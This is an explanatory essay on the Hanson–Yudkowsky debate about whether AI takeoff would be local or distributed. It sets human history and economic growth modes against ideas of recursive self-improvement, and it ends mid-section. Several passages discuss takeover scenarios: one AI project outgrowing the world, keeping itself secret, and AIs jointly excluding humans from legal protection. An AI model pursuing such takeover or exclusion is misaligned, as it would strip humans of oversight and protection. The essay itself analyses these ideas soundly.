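# Accumulated Knowledge or Raw Intelligence: What Made Humans Powerful, and What It Implies for AI Takeoff

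## What do Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or AI-foom debate, is a long-running disagreement about how artificial intelligence will overtake human ability. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky holds that a single AI built by one team could well improve itself until it is stronger than everyone else on Earth combined. Hanson gives that scenario a small chance. He also expects machines to become far more capable than people, but he expects the advance to come from many developers across the economy, with none far ahead of the rest.

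Much of the disagreement is about what made humans powerful. In roughly ten thousand years, humans went from foraging in small bands to running a worldwide industrial civilization, with nearly the same brains throughout. Hanson takes this as a sign that human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge and the institutions and trade that spread it. Yudkowsky attributes that power to the general intelligence that produces the knowledge. The answer matters for AI because a small team might conceivably discover a better design for a mind, but could hardly discover a civilization's worth of knowledge.

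### The exchanges, 2008 to 2013

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued in June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed. The main exchange began that November, when Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. UberTool improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that it would have to be doing something on the scale of the first animal brains or the first human brains, and that the invention of farming was too low a standard. Hanson, by contrast, considered farming one of the greatest breaks in history. They kept posting until mid-December without settling the matter. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*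 (2013), along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller and a long summary by Kaj Sotala.

On 29 June 2011 they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. Hanson reported in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, that Yudkowsky led the vote 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it. Hanson made little of his win because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. A commenter in *hanson debating yudkowsky jun 2011*, a LessWrong forum thread, pointed out a better reason to ignore it, which is that twenty people who voted the first time did not vote the second time, and the margin moved by only six.

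The wording of the motion deserves more attention than the score because it sets a fairly undemanding comparison. Hanson told the audience that Edinburgh gained something from being there at the start of the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. A listener could vote for Yudkowsky because they thought the first AI developers would do much better than Edinburgh, without believing that any of them would end up controlling the world.

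Hanson wrote another post on the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong, but the 2008 posts and the 2011 transcript contain the core of each side's case.

### Content, architecture and takeoff

In December 2008 Hanson proposed the terms "content" and "architecture" to describe their disagreement. A system's content is its many small, separable features, and its architecture is the few features that matter most and are hardest to separate from the rest. In minds and societies, content is the facts, skills, methods, tools and ways of organising they have learned. Architecture is the general design of a mind, which determines how well it learns and reasons on any subject. For example, a cook's recipes are content, while the memory and judgement she used to learn them, and could have used to learn carpentry instead, are part of her architecture.

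Hanson compared minds to cities. He predicted that if planners laid out a new city in the desert, with better-placed streets, subways and pipes than New York's, and invited the world to move in, few people would. He thought layout matters somewhat, but that New York is productive mostly because a great many people do a great many specific things there.

The line between architecture and content is blurry, and Hanson and Yudkowsky drew it in different places. Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence "is mostly about architecture", but he counted as architecture some things that look like knowledge, such as knowing to search one's surroundings for causes. His prime example was the Bayes net, a mathematical diagram that records which things influence which others and with what probability. Hanson replied in 2011 that if this "architecture" turned out to be a million little pieces, he would call it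 content. Their disagreement is therefore partly about labels, but they also disagree about whether there are a few general improvements, still undiscovered, that would make a mind much better at learning everything.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Progress may speed up for everyone at once, but in a local takeoff, or "foom", one AI or one project quickly outgrows the rest of the world combined.

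An intelligence explosion is one way a takeoff might happen. Yudkowsky credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine more intelligent than its designers would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Many firms, each using the others' AI systems to improve its own, would also be in an intelligence explosion, so the loop need not run inside a single project.

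### Fast and local

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how local rapid change would be when it starts, not about how fast change might eventually become. In 2011, an audience member seemed to think the dispute was about speed and asked what sort of technology would be explosive enough to win Hanson over. Hanson corrected him: "It's about how local that rate of change might start."

Hanson was predicting an upheaval by ordinary standards. From past accelerations in economic growth, he estimated that the next one could cut the time the world economy takes to double to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky put the current doubling time at about sixteen years. Hanson could imagine the whole AI sector growing at a tremendous rate while its firms shared standards and bought each other's products, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others.

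Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on extreme speed. Hanson often described him as predicting a takeover within about a week, and Yudkowsky did think that a takeoff, if it came, would probably look fast to humans. But he wrote that a takeoff lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local takeoff, and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

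That exchange also shows that speed still matters, because a longer takeoff gives rivals more time to copy the leader and governments more time to stop it. Hanson also objected to the speed, arguing that going from insignificance to world domination in a week meant growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky said that this did not sound right to him either, so they were closer on timing than their rhetoric suggested. He had in mind a number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it mastered nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), and further growth after that.

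Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed widely about locality. In November 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%", so the second figure is Hanson's interpretation of Yudkowsky's view. "Hand-coded" excludes whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain, which Hanson expected to arrive before any AI that programmers had written directly. His estimate covers only this scenario, not the overall chance that AI will be dangerous or disruptive. In the same post he said they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. He said at Jane Street that somebody should be working on Yudkowsky's scenario, and that Yudkowsky seemed like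 a good candidate.

The dispute over locality is about whether one machine's goals will decide everything. If Hanson is right that they won't, it still doesn't follow that humans would be safe among many powerful machines. In a comment on one of Hanson's last posts of 2008, Yudkowsky said it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. If AIs did race ahead of humans, he thought, they could agree among themselves to exclude humans from the legal system. Hanson doubted this, because the AIs would depend on that same system to keep the peace with one another.

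### From human history to one AI project

Hanson and Yudkowsky start from the same facts. By rough estimates, a few million people were alive when farming began somewhat more than ten thousand years ago. The population reached about one billion in 1800 and is more than eight billion now, and each person today commands far more energy and machinery than a forager did. The brain changed little in that time. Yudkowsky wrote that people today have a prefrontal cortex, a temporal cortex and a cerebellum "just like the first inventors of agriculture". Hanson likewise attributes the growth to culture rather than better brains. Both treat the brain as constant over this period, which is an approximation.

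They draw opposite conclusions. Hanson infers that if the brain stayed the same while human power grew a thousandfold or more, the growth came from content. Yudkowsky replies that people overlook the brain because it is always there while they admire what it produces. Since nobody in those ten thousand years could redesign the mind doing the thinking, he does not expect the period's growth rates to hold once somebody can.

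Hanson and Yudkowsky both think that architecture and content matter, but they disagree about what more of each would add. Hanson accepts that humans have something new that other apes lack, and that evolution, a clumsy design process, has probably left substantial architectural improvements undiscovered. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that, once running, takes a great deal of human knowledge from the Internet. But Hanson expects future minds to be powerful mainly because of vast content and computing power, with architectural advances adding only a little. Yudkowsky expects a better architecture to generate content so quickly that a head start in content no longer matters much.

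Forecasting how one AI project will go takes several steps of inference, and any of them could be wrong. The first step is to ask what made humans powerful, and the main evidence is the comparison with chimpanzees. If the answer is mostly accumulated knowledge, a new AI project with a clever design but no knowledge would have to acquire what humans learned over thousands of years.

Even if architecture matters more than accumulated knowledge, a project could pull far ahead only if improvements in architecture come in large lumps, because a hundred teams making small improvements will tend to stay level. Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that researchers needed about ten more deep insights to build a working general intelligence, each comparable in size to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He admitted that this was more an impression from reading the field than something he could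 prove. Hanson replied that, in his reading, the economic literature on innovation finds that most value comes from many small advances. He saw no reason why progress in something as broad as intelligence, which covers nearly every mental task, should depend on a few discoveries.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much AI projects would learn from one another. Even a large insight gives a project no lasting lead if everyone else has it within a month. Hanson said that farming spread about half by farmers taking over new land and half by their neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. The first humans displaced their competitors far more completely, which he attributed to other species being unable to copy them or trade with them. He thought AI firms would resemble the farmers, as software companies in Silicon Valley do. Those companies settle there knowing that departing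 employees will take secrets with them and that other firms' employees will bring secrets in. Yudkowsky thought that AI projects of the day resembled separate species, each rewriting its own code and borrowing little. As for leaks, he joked that his team was not planning to have any windows in the basement.

Hanson fairly summarized Yudkowsky's full scenario on Overcoming Bias in 2011. In it, one team finds a powerful insight into thinking in general and builds an AI that embodies it. That AI then searches for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams together, even though the others share their results. It finds one, restructures itself, and repeats this until it can learn the world's specific knowledge faster than the world can. Hanson stipulated that the speed of silicon and the ease of editing code do not count towards the AI's lead, because every competing team has those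 advantages too.

Hanson conceded one case in which a single group might leap ahead. A brain emulation is useless until it is right, at which point it has everything the original person knew. If computing were already cheap when a group first got an emulation right, that group could run many copies at once. Hanson thought this timing unlikely, but his concession shows that a sudden lead can come from content as well as from a new architecture, provided the content arrives all at once.

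Yudkowsky complained at Jane Street that Hanson kept switching between claiming that no machine could be vastly more able than today's minds and claiming that the world would make such an advance together. These claims are different, and Hanson had granted more than once that a box the size of a brain could be vastly more powerful than a brain. He only needs to show that many contributors will build it to win the argument about locality.

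## How does Hanson read ten thousand years of growth?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 1998 working paper last revised in December 2000, Hanson divides human economic history into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. He estimates that each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it. He bases his forecast of an economy that doubles within weeks on these modes, and they are also the source of much of his confidence that better brains had little to do with farming or industry.

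### Three modes

Hanson tried to explain the history of world product, the market value of everything people produce. Direct estimates exist only for the last century or two, so he used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred earlier values from population. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, and a society that learned to grow more food ended up with more people rather than richer ones, so its population is a fair guide to what it could produce. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found support for this in data from the years 1 to 1500, when better land and technology led to denser populations but made no significant difference to living standards.

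Hanson found that three steady growth rates, suitably joined, reproduced two million years of world product with an average error of 1.7%. These are the figures from the May 2000 revision, with the speed-ups calculated from his doubling times:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it becomes the largest part of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times |
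| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

To estimate how much growth sped up with hunting, Hanson compared it with the earlier growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He admitted that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output.

The last row of the table looks odd because the world economy has never doubled in six years, and few people would say that industry took over in 2020. Both figures result from the way Hanson combined the modes. He set total output at (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode and y is the output of the new one. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When a is 1, it is ordinary addition. When a is large, the total stays close to the larger output, so the economy switches abruptly from one growth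 rate to the other. When a is close to zero, the changeover is very slow.

The best fit had an a of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. If so, the world is still partway through a slow changeover, and growth has not yet fully reached the underlying six-year doubling time.

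Growth since then has been slower than the formula implies. At the crossover in 2020, when the two modes contribute equally, the economy's growth rate should be the average of their separate rates, or one doubling every twelve and a half years. But David Roodman, who studied long-run growth for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put world output in 2019 at $74 trillion, twice its level nineteen years earlier.

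In 2008, Hanson gave general readers a simpler account in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. Over two million years of hunting and gathering, he wrote, about 10,000 protohumans became about 4 million modern humans. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one roughly every quarter of a million years. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years.

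The same year, Hanson made the argument in a blog post, "Outside View of the Singularity". An outside view is a forecast based on similar past cases rather than on the details of the case at hand. Hanson's cases, as Yudkowsky quotes them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, were animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He said each new mode had appeared "with little warning".

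### The next mode

Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. If growth sped up by a factor of about 144, as it did from farming to industry, the economy would double in 16 days. The speed-up from hunting to farming, about 246, gives 9 days, and the one from brain growth to hunting gives about 15. Hanson reported these as 2.3, 1.3 and 2.1 weeks.

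He also sketched what such a change might look like if it first became noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the whole period from two million BC to 2040.

In IEEE Spectrum he gave the range as a week to a month, but the figures in that article don't produce it. He started from a 15-year doubling time and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, which give about three weeks to three months. The same speed-ups applied to the earlier paper's 6.3-year doubling time give 9 to 38 days, which is much closer to the published range, so he may have carried the range over from that paper.

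The choice of model matters more. Hanson also tried adding up four exponential curves, with an average error of 1.8%, barely worse than before. This version splits the industrial era into two curves, one doubling every 58 years and the other every 15. Since the jumps into and between these curves are small, the next doubling time could be about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past jump the next one matches. A forecast in weeks therefore depends largely on counting the Industrial Revolution as one jump instead of two.

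Hanson preferred the CES model, but it did worse on the one forecasting test he ran. With only data up to 1900, he used each model to forecast how much world product would grow by 2000. The sum of exponentials gave a factor of 35, close to the actual 37, while the CES model gave 22. The CES model's eventual doubling time of 6.4 years was almost right, but it put the arrival of industry forty years too late. Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

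His dates for the next transition are therefore loose. The hunting economy doubled about nine times before farming took over, and the farming economy about seven times before industry did. The industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, so by that pattern a new mode was overdue. If industry lasts 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next mode should arrive by about 2075. The paper's various estimates range from 1963 to 2162. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

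Hanson thought machines able to do human work were the most likely cause. Most innovations improve one sector, and no sector is large enough for that to transform the whole economy. He noted that even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing capital cheaper, and that capital was less than a tenth of American output. Wages, by contrast, were about two thirds of income in rich countries. If firms could manufacture workers, they would no longer have to wait for people to grow up and go to school, and the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. Machines that do most mental tasks about as well as people and are cheap to copy would be enough for his forecast, even if they were no smarter than people.

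### Why farming and industry began when they did

A growth curve doesn't identify what set off each acceleration, and Yudkowsky objects that such curves are effects rather than causes. But Hanson did propose causes in a June 2008 post, which appears in his collection with Yudkowsky.

Hanson thinks farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. Foragers had to keep moving because they could not live off the plants near any one place. Over many generations, they picked up small pieces of knowledge about how to manage the plants and animals around them. Hanson rejects writing as the cause, even though it appeared at roughly the same time, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming.

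His account of industry is similar. He guesses that the key was a network of specialists who worked somewhat as scientists do, and that no such network could form until the economy was large and dense enough. A person can spend a lifetime on one narrow subject only if there are enough other people to support the work, build on it and use it. He doesn't credit a scientific way of thinking, which he says "popped up periodically in many times and places" without being much use by itself. In 2011 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that people had probably tried things similar to science many times before, but on too small a scale, and that science needed no change in the design of the brain.

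Hanson had some evidence for this from the growth of scientific publishing. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Science was already growing at a rate that the whole economy reached only much later, as one would expect if a small new sector were expanding inside an old economy. Before that, Hanson suggested, innovations had mostly spread as seeds and artifacts.

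Hanson rightly called the evidence weak. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so it is fairly easy to find some measure of science that matches the later growth of the economy. Even the broadest of these measures took longer to double than the six years in his preferred model.

A theory of growth modes has to explain why the economy didn't grow faster earlier if it was capable of doing so. Hanson's explanation is that a new mode requires a minimum scale, so people could not have started one in a world that was too small, too thinly settled or too ignorant to support it. He also considered a version involving luck, in which a larger economy makes more attempts and so is more likely to stumble on a new mode. In both versions, a bigger economy can do things that a smaller one with the same brains cannot.

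In a 2011 Overcoming Bias post, Hanson added that whatever first set humans apart made the number of people the land could support grow faster, but did not immediately raise it. He thought the same was true of farming and industry. He inferred that each transition came from better ways of spreading innovations, and that any improvement in the human brain must have helped mainly with spreading them too.

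Suppose a new tool doubles everyone's harvest. The land can then feed twice as many people, but after that growth continues at its old rate. A better way of passing on inventions has little effect at first, but it speeds up growth itself because every later invention reaches more people sooner. A mind better at making inventions would also speed up growth. The pattern Hanson describes therefore suggests a change in how quickly useful knowledge built up, but we can't tell from it whether people were sharing more or thinking better.

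The pattern itself is also doubtful for farming. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel looked at archaeological studies that use radiocarbon dates to estimate past populations. In many of them, a region's population grew rapidly at about the time intensive farming began there, then levelled off or fell. This looks more like a single increase in the number of people the land could feed than a lasting increase in the growth rate.

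Historians have many explanations of industrialisation besides Hanson's. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel summarised one by the economic historian Robert Allen. In Allen's account, expanding trade made English wages unusually high, which gave employers a reason to look for labour-saving machines, and England had cheap coal to run them. Manufacturing and trade also made more people literate and numerate. Like Hanson's explanation, Allen's emphasises commerce and skilled workers and doesn't require a better brain, but it depends on English prices and coal as well as on the size of the economy.

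### Group size and technology

If human power comes from accumulated knowledge, people with the same brains should achieve more in larger, better-connected groups. Anthropologists have tested this mainly by comparing toolkits.

The best-known case is Tasmania. After rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia, its people gave up several technologies their ancestors had used, including bone tools. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the population was too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but occasionally one does better. A large group has enough learners that someone surpasses the teacher fairly regularly, so skill improves. In a small group, even the best learner usually falls a little short, so the more difficult skills decay.

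Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in the food-producing tools of 40 groups of farmers and herders. The relationship held in a multiple regression that controlled for other factors.

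Laboratory studies avoid some of the problems of comparing real societies, which differ in climate, diet and much else. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of different sizes play a computer game in which players learned from one another how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The larger groups were better at preserving what they knew and improved on it more often. This is good evidence that group size can matter when people's abilities are similar, though making a virtual net is much easier than maintaining a seafaring tradition for centuries.

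Connections between groups may lead to more inventions than population size alone would. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) describes a model in which separate populations make their own inventions and migrants bring these together, so that people can combine them into new ones. In this model, a small change in population has a disproportionately large effect on the number of things people know how to do. The paper also draws on experiments in which groups with different inventions combined them into useful new ones.

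In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues published a broad critique of this research. They argued that the models depend on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn, and that the ethnographic and archaeological evidence does not support them. Collard knew the evidence for the effect of population size, because he had also led the study of farmers and herders that supported it.

Two years earlier, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, had shown that how much population matters in models of Tasmania's losses and similar episodes depends on how complexity is defined. When Querbes and his co-authors substituted a definition by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, population mattered much less. They saw nothing in the available evidence that could settle which definition was right.

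The evidence for the population hypothesis is weakest for hunter-gatherers. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) quotes a review by Collard and colleagues in which more than two thirds of the tests of the hypothesis failed to support it. Hunter-gatherers' risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of their toolkits better than their population density does. That makes sense if people who face frequent shortages need more specialised tools.

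Henrich and other defenders of the hypothesis replied that the relevant number is how many people learn from one another. That number may be very different from a named tribe's headcount, since people marry, trade and visit across tribal boundaries. This is a fair objection to tests that rely on headcounts, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because archaeologists can seldom tell who learned from whom.

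The mixed results among hunter-gatherers only modestly weaken Hanson's case, because his explanations of farming and industry concern large populations and dense networks, and the evidence from farming societies and experiments is stronger. But he can't assume that scale drove progress throughout prehistory.

### Steady modes or a smooth curve?

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a simpler model of the same history, in which growth has no distinct modes and keeps accelerating. He assumed that more people have more ideas, and that better technology lets the land support more people, so in his model a larger population grows faster.

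Roodman writes this kind of growth as g = s × y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy and s is a constant. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is 1, as Kremer found for population, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only twice as long as the first one, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Each doubling then takes about two thirds as long as the one before, and the curve still reaches infinity, but less abruptly.

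Even if Kremer is right about growth modes, Hanson could keep much of his view of human power. In Kremer's model, too, people with the same brains grow more powerful because ideas accumulate and there are more people to have them. But Hanson would have to give up the sudden transitions between modes and his calculation of the next doubling time, which depends on them.

Hanson tested a smooth curve against his modes, and it did badly. The best simple hyperbola, an accelerating curve, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison is a little unfair, because a simple hyperbola has only two or three adjustable numbers. Each of Hanson's exponentials needs a starting level and a growth rate, so four of them have eight, as does his CES version. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours continuous acceleration, made a similar complaint in the discussion of Garfinkel's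 post, and added that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly.

Roodman's more basic complaint was that hardly anyone in this literature, including Hanson, has said exactly how to measure a good fit. Any curve fits if every departure from it is counted as error. A proper test has to state what kind of errors the model allows and check whether the actual errors are of that kind. Roodman built random shocks into his own model so that he could run such a test, and the result partly favoured Hanson. After fitting the model to data from 10,000 BC to 1700, he found that world output in 1820 was surprisingly high, with a probability of only about 0.1 under the model. He concluded that growth may well accelerate in episodes, though he knew of no simple theory that would produce them.

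The early data are too poor to settle the question, and the steady growth in Hanson's hunting mode depends a good deal on how he dated one population estimate. For the period before 10,000 BC, he replaced De Long's figures with two estimates, about ten thousand people at 2 million BC and about half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC. He placed the half million in the middle of that range, at 750,000 BC. With his later figure of 4 million people when farming began, this gives a doubling time of about 220,000 years before 750,000 BC and 250,000 years after it. Had he placed the half million at 1 million BC, growth would appear to have slowed by nearly half after that date. Had he placed it at 500,000 BC, growth would appear to have sped up by more than half.

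In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor", but he works out what archaeologists should find. If his model is right, growth should have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. Many scholars had instead described a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago. Hanson cited newer finds that pointed to gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages.

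These finds count against a creative explosion 50,000 years ago, but believers in continuous acceleration would expect them too. They also fit poorly with Hanson's own CES model, in which the change from hunting to farming was sharp and the change to industry was gradual.

Garfinkel mainly disputed the smooth curve. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When Garfinkel fitted a curve to the population data up to 1700, he could not rule out ordinary exponential growth, because the confidence interval for the exponent that Roodman calls B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, with zero well inside it. He thought a single change around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

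Christiano replied with a rough calculation. The usual estimates suggest that the population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up somewhere between the start of farming and the start of industry. But Christiano agreed that the estimate for the year 0 might easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible, and the evidence for acceleration mostly disappears.

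Hanson's version can avoid the problem even with the usual estimates. In his model, the farming economy overtook hunting only around 4856 BC. It doubled every 909 years, so it would have grown about fortyfold between then and the year 0. Before 4856 BC, the slow growth of hunting would have limited total growth.

Growth has slowed in recent decades, when a smooth curve should have kept rising. Christiano acknowledged that this slowdown is unexpected under his preferred model, though he thought it was unexpected under Hanson's too. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points to population as one reason. Birth rates fall in very rich societies, and population growth alone could not double the economy much faster than every ten or twenty years without radical changes in fertility. This limit might not hold if machines could replace human labour, which Hanson's next mode also requires.

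Hanson's distinct modes, like a smooth curve, lead to something like a singularity unless growth runs into physical limits. Roodman pointed out that if Hanson's pattern continued, another mode could follow the next one within days and double the economy in seconds.

Garfinkel also doubts Hanson's steady growth modes. He called the three exponentials the neatest alternative to a smooth curve, but thought it more likely that growth in each era was a "hard-to-characterize mess" beneath some rough ceiling. He suspected that different things drove growth at different times. Human evolution may have been the main driver in the foraging era, in which case brains did not stay the same during Hanson's hunting mode. Farming populations grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and acquiring draft animals, while industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research. If Garfinkel is right,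 there is little reason to expect the next speed-up to be about as large as the last two.

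## How does Yudkowsky read the same history?

Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that the economy grew roughly as Hanson describes, but he thinks population and output are the wrong things to plot. He wants to track the search for good designs and ideas, asking what does the searching and whether its discoveries improve the searcher. He argues that for almost all of history they didn't. Natural selection worked the same way after it produced a better amoeba, and farmers with a better plough still thought with the same brains.

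In his collected posts with Hanson, Yudkowsky uses "optimization" to mean a search that hits a very small target in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that could travel, let alone something as good as the original car. Natural selection and human thought can both reach such improbable results, but human thought is much faster. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

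### Five levels

In December 2008 Yudkowsky sorted the work behind any solved problem into five levels, using the design of a bridge as his example.

| Level | What it is | Its part in the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever designs the mind | Natural selection produced the engineer's brain |
| Cognitive | The mind's own workings, mostly hidden from its owner | The engineer's brain sees, remembers and reasons |
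| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find things out | Science and mathematics gave people a way to study gravity and steel |
| Knowledge | Facts about the world | The engineer knows how gravity works and how much weight steel can support |
| Object | A particular problem | The engineer designs this bridge |

He admitted that the boundaries are partly arbitrary, but the order matters because a change near the top of the table affects everything below it. A new fact about steel improves some bridges. A better way of doing science turns up many new facts, and a better brain would be better at all of this work. In Hanson's terms, the cognitive level is architecture, while knowledge and metaknowledge are content.

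Suppose someone asks a sophisticated AI to write a chess program. It uses what it knows to write one, much as a human programmer would. Now suppose someone asks it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself. Its problem-solving has then improved its own mind, as natural selection improved human minds, and a slightly better mind takes on the next problem. Yudkowsky reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case. He complained that people often told him humanity was already improving itself, even though inventing science had not redesigned anyone's brain.

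### Constant brains and growing knowledge

In Yudkowsky's reading, the top two levels stayed constant during the Holocene while the other three grew. He wrote that, to a first approximation, natural selection "held still during human cultural development". He considered one possible exception, the economic historian Gregory Clark's suggestion that some populations evolved more patience and more industrious habits between 1200 and 1800. Yudkowsky thought that even if Clark was right, this adjusted a few settings in an existing design and was nothing like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

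Growth therefore came from knowledge that helped people find more knowledge. Understanding gravity, for instance, may make it easier to understand a coiled spring. Science and professional specialisation sped this up by changing how people looked for knowledge, and farming may have helped by increasing the number of people looking. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the much longer period before it, when natural selection worked at a roughly constant rate and improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains, which stayed roughly constant, then improved knowledge and technology exponentially or a little faster.

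He had second thoughts about that last claim. In a postscript, he said that goods and resources clearly grow exponentially because people reinvest them, but that he was less sure about knowledge. He doubted that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history, though he thought it had surely learned more since 1500 than in all the time before. If knowledge has grown more slowly than output, some of the growth that seems to come from ideas building on ideas came from people building more farms and factories.

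Histories of technology contain little about the brain, and Yudkowsky thinks this is because people can't observe their own brains at work. You see things without knowing how your visual cortex identifies them. An engineer can trace a good bridge back to a fact about steel or a course in mathematics, but not to the way her hippocampus stores memories, and she doesn't know how much worse her bridges would be if it stored them slightly less well. Comparing herself with colleagues won't help much because they have nearly the same brain, and Yudkowsky wrote that you basically have to look at a chimpanzee to see the brain's circuitry vary.

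He also pointed out that good advice does little to change the brain that receives it. Working out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, did not make the first person to do so an ideal reasoner. AI researchers had spent years entering facts into programs as networks of linked words, which in Yudkowsky's view had produced no real intelligence. He compared the result to a tape recorder playing back human speech.

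This explains why people might undervalue the brain, but not by how much. A brain that hardly changed during the Holocene could have contributed a lot or a little to the growth, and people wouldn't notice its contribution through introspection in either case.

### From farming to writing

Yudkowsky hadn't thought of farming when he was considering major innovations. After Hanson raised it, Yudkowsky worked out in a comment how it might have developed. In his account, evolution had already given people language, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to plan ahead. Some of them noticed that sown seeds become plants, realised that this would be useful in six months, and told their friends and children. In some places, badly fed farmers then replaced well-fed foragers, in numbers a hundred times as large. Once farmers grew more than they needed, tax collectors took the surplus,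 which supported governments, cities and specialised workers. People in the cities invented writing.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from that November, he also traced writing back to farming. Farmers stay in one place and do much the same thing every year, so they trade repeatedly. Repeated trade leads to debt records, and writing grew out of those records. Yudkowsky calls a sequence like this, in which one development makes the next possible, a cascade. He thinks cascades can look like sudden breaks in the historical record even when the people or processes behind them are working no faster than before.

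Much of this is compatible with Hanson's account, and no step in it requires a better brain. The two accounts differ over why the extra people mattered. Unlike Kremer, Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing and telephones. He suspected that the bigger gain came from one person being able to spend a lifetime thinking about a subject, rather than a hundred farmers thinking about it occasionally.

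Hanson replied that by "farming" he meant whatever had made growth rates jump at that time. He accepted writing as part of the cascade but not as the main cause of the jump. He found specialisation more promising but still had trouble seeing it as the cause. Yudkowsky's own sequence supports Hanson on writing, because writing comes last, after the rise in population that it would have to explain.

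### Growth that feeds back

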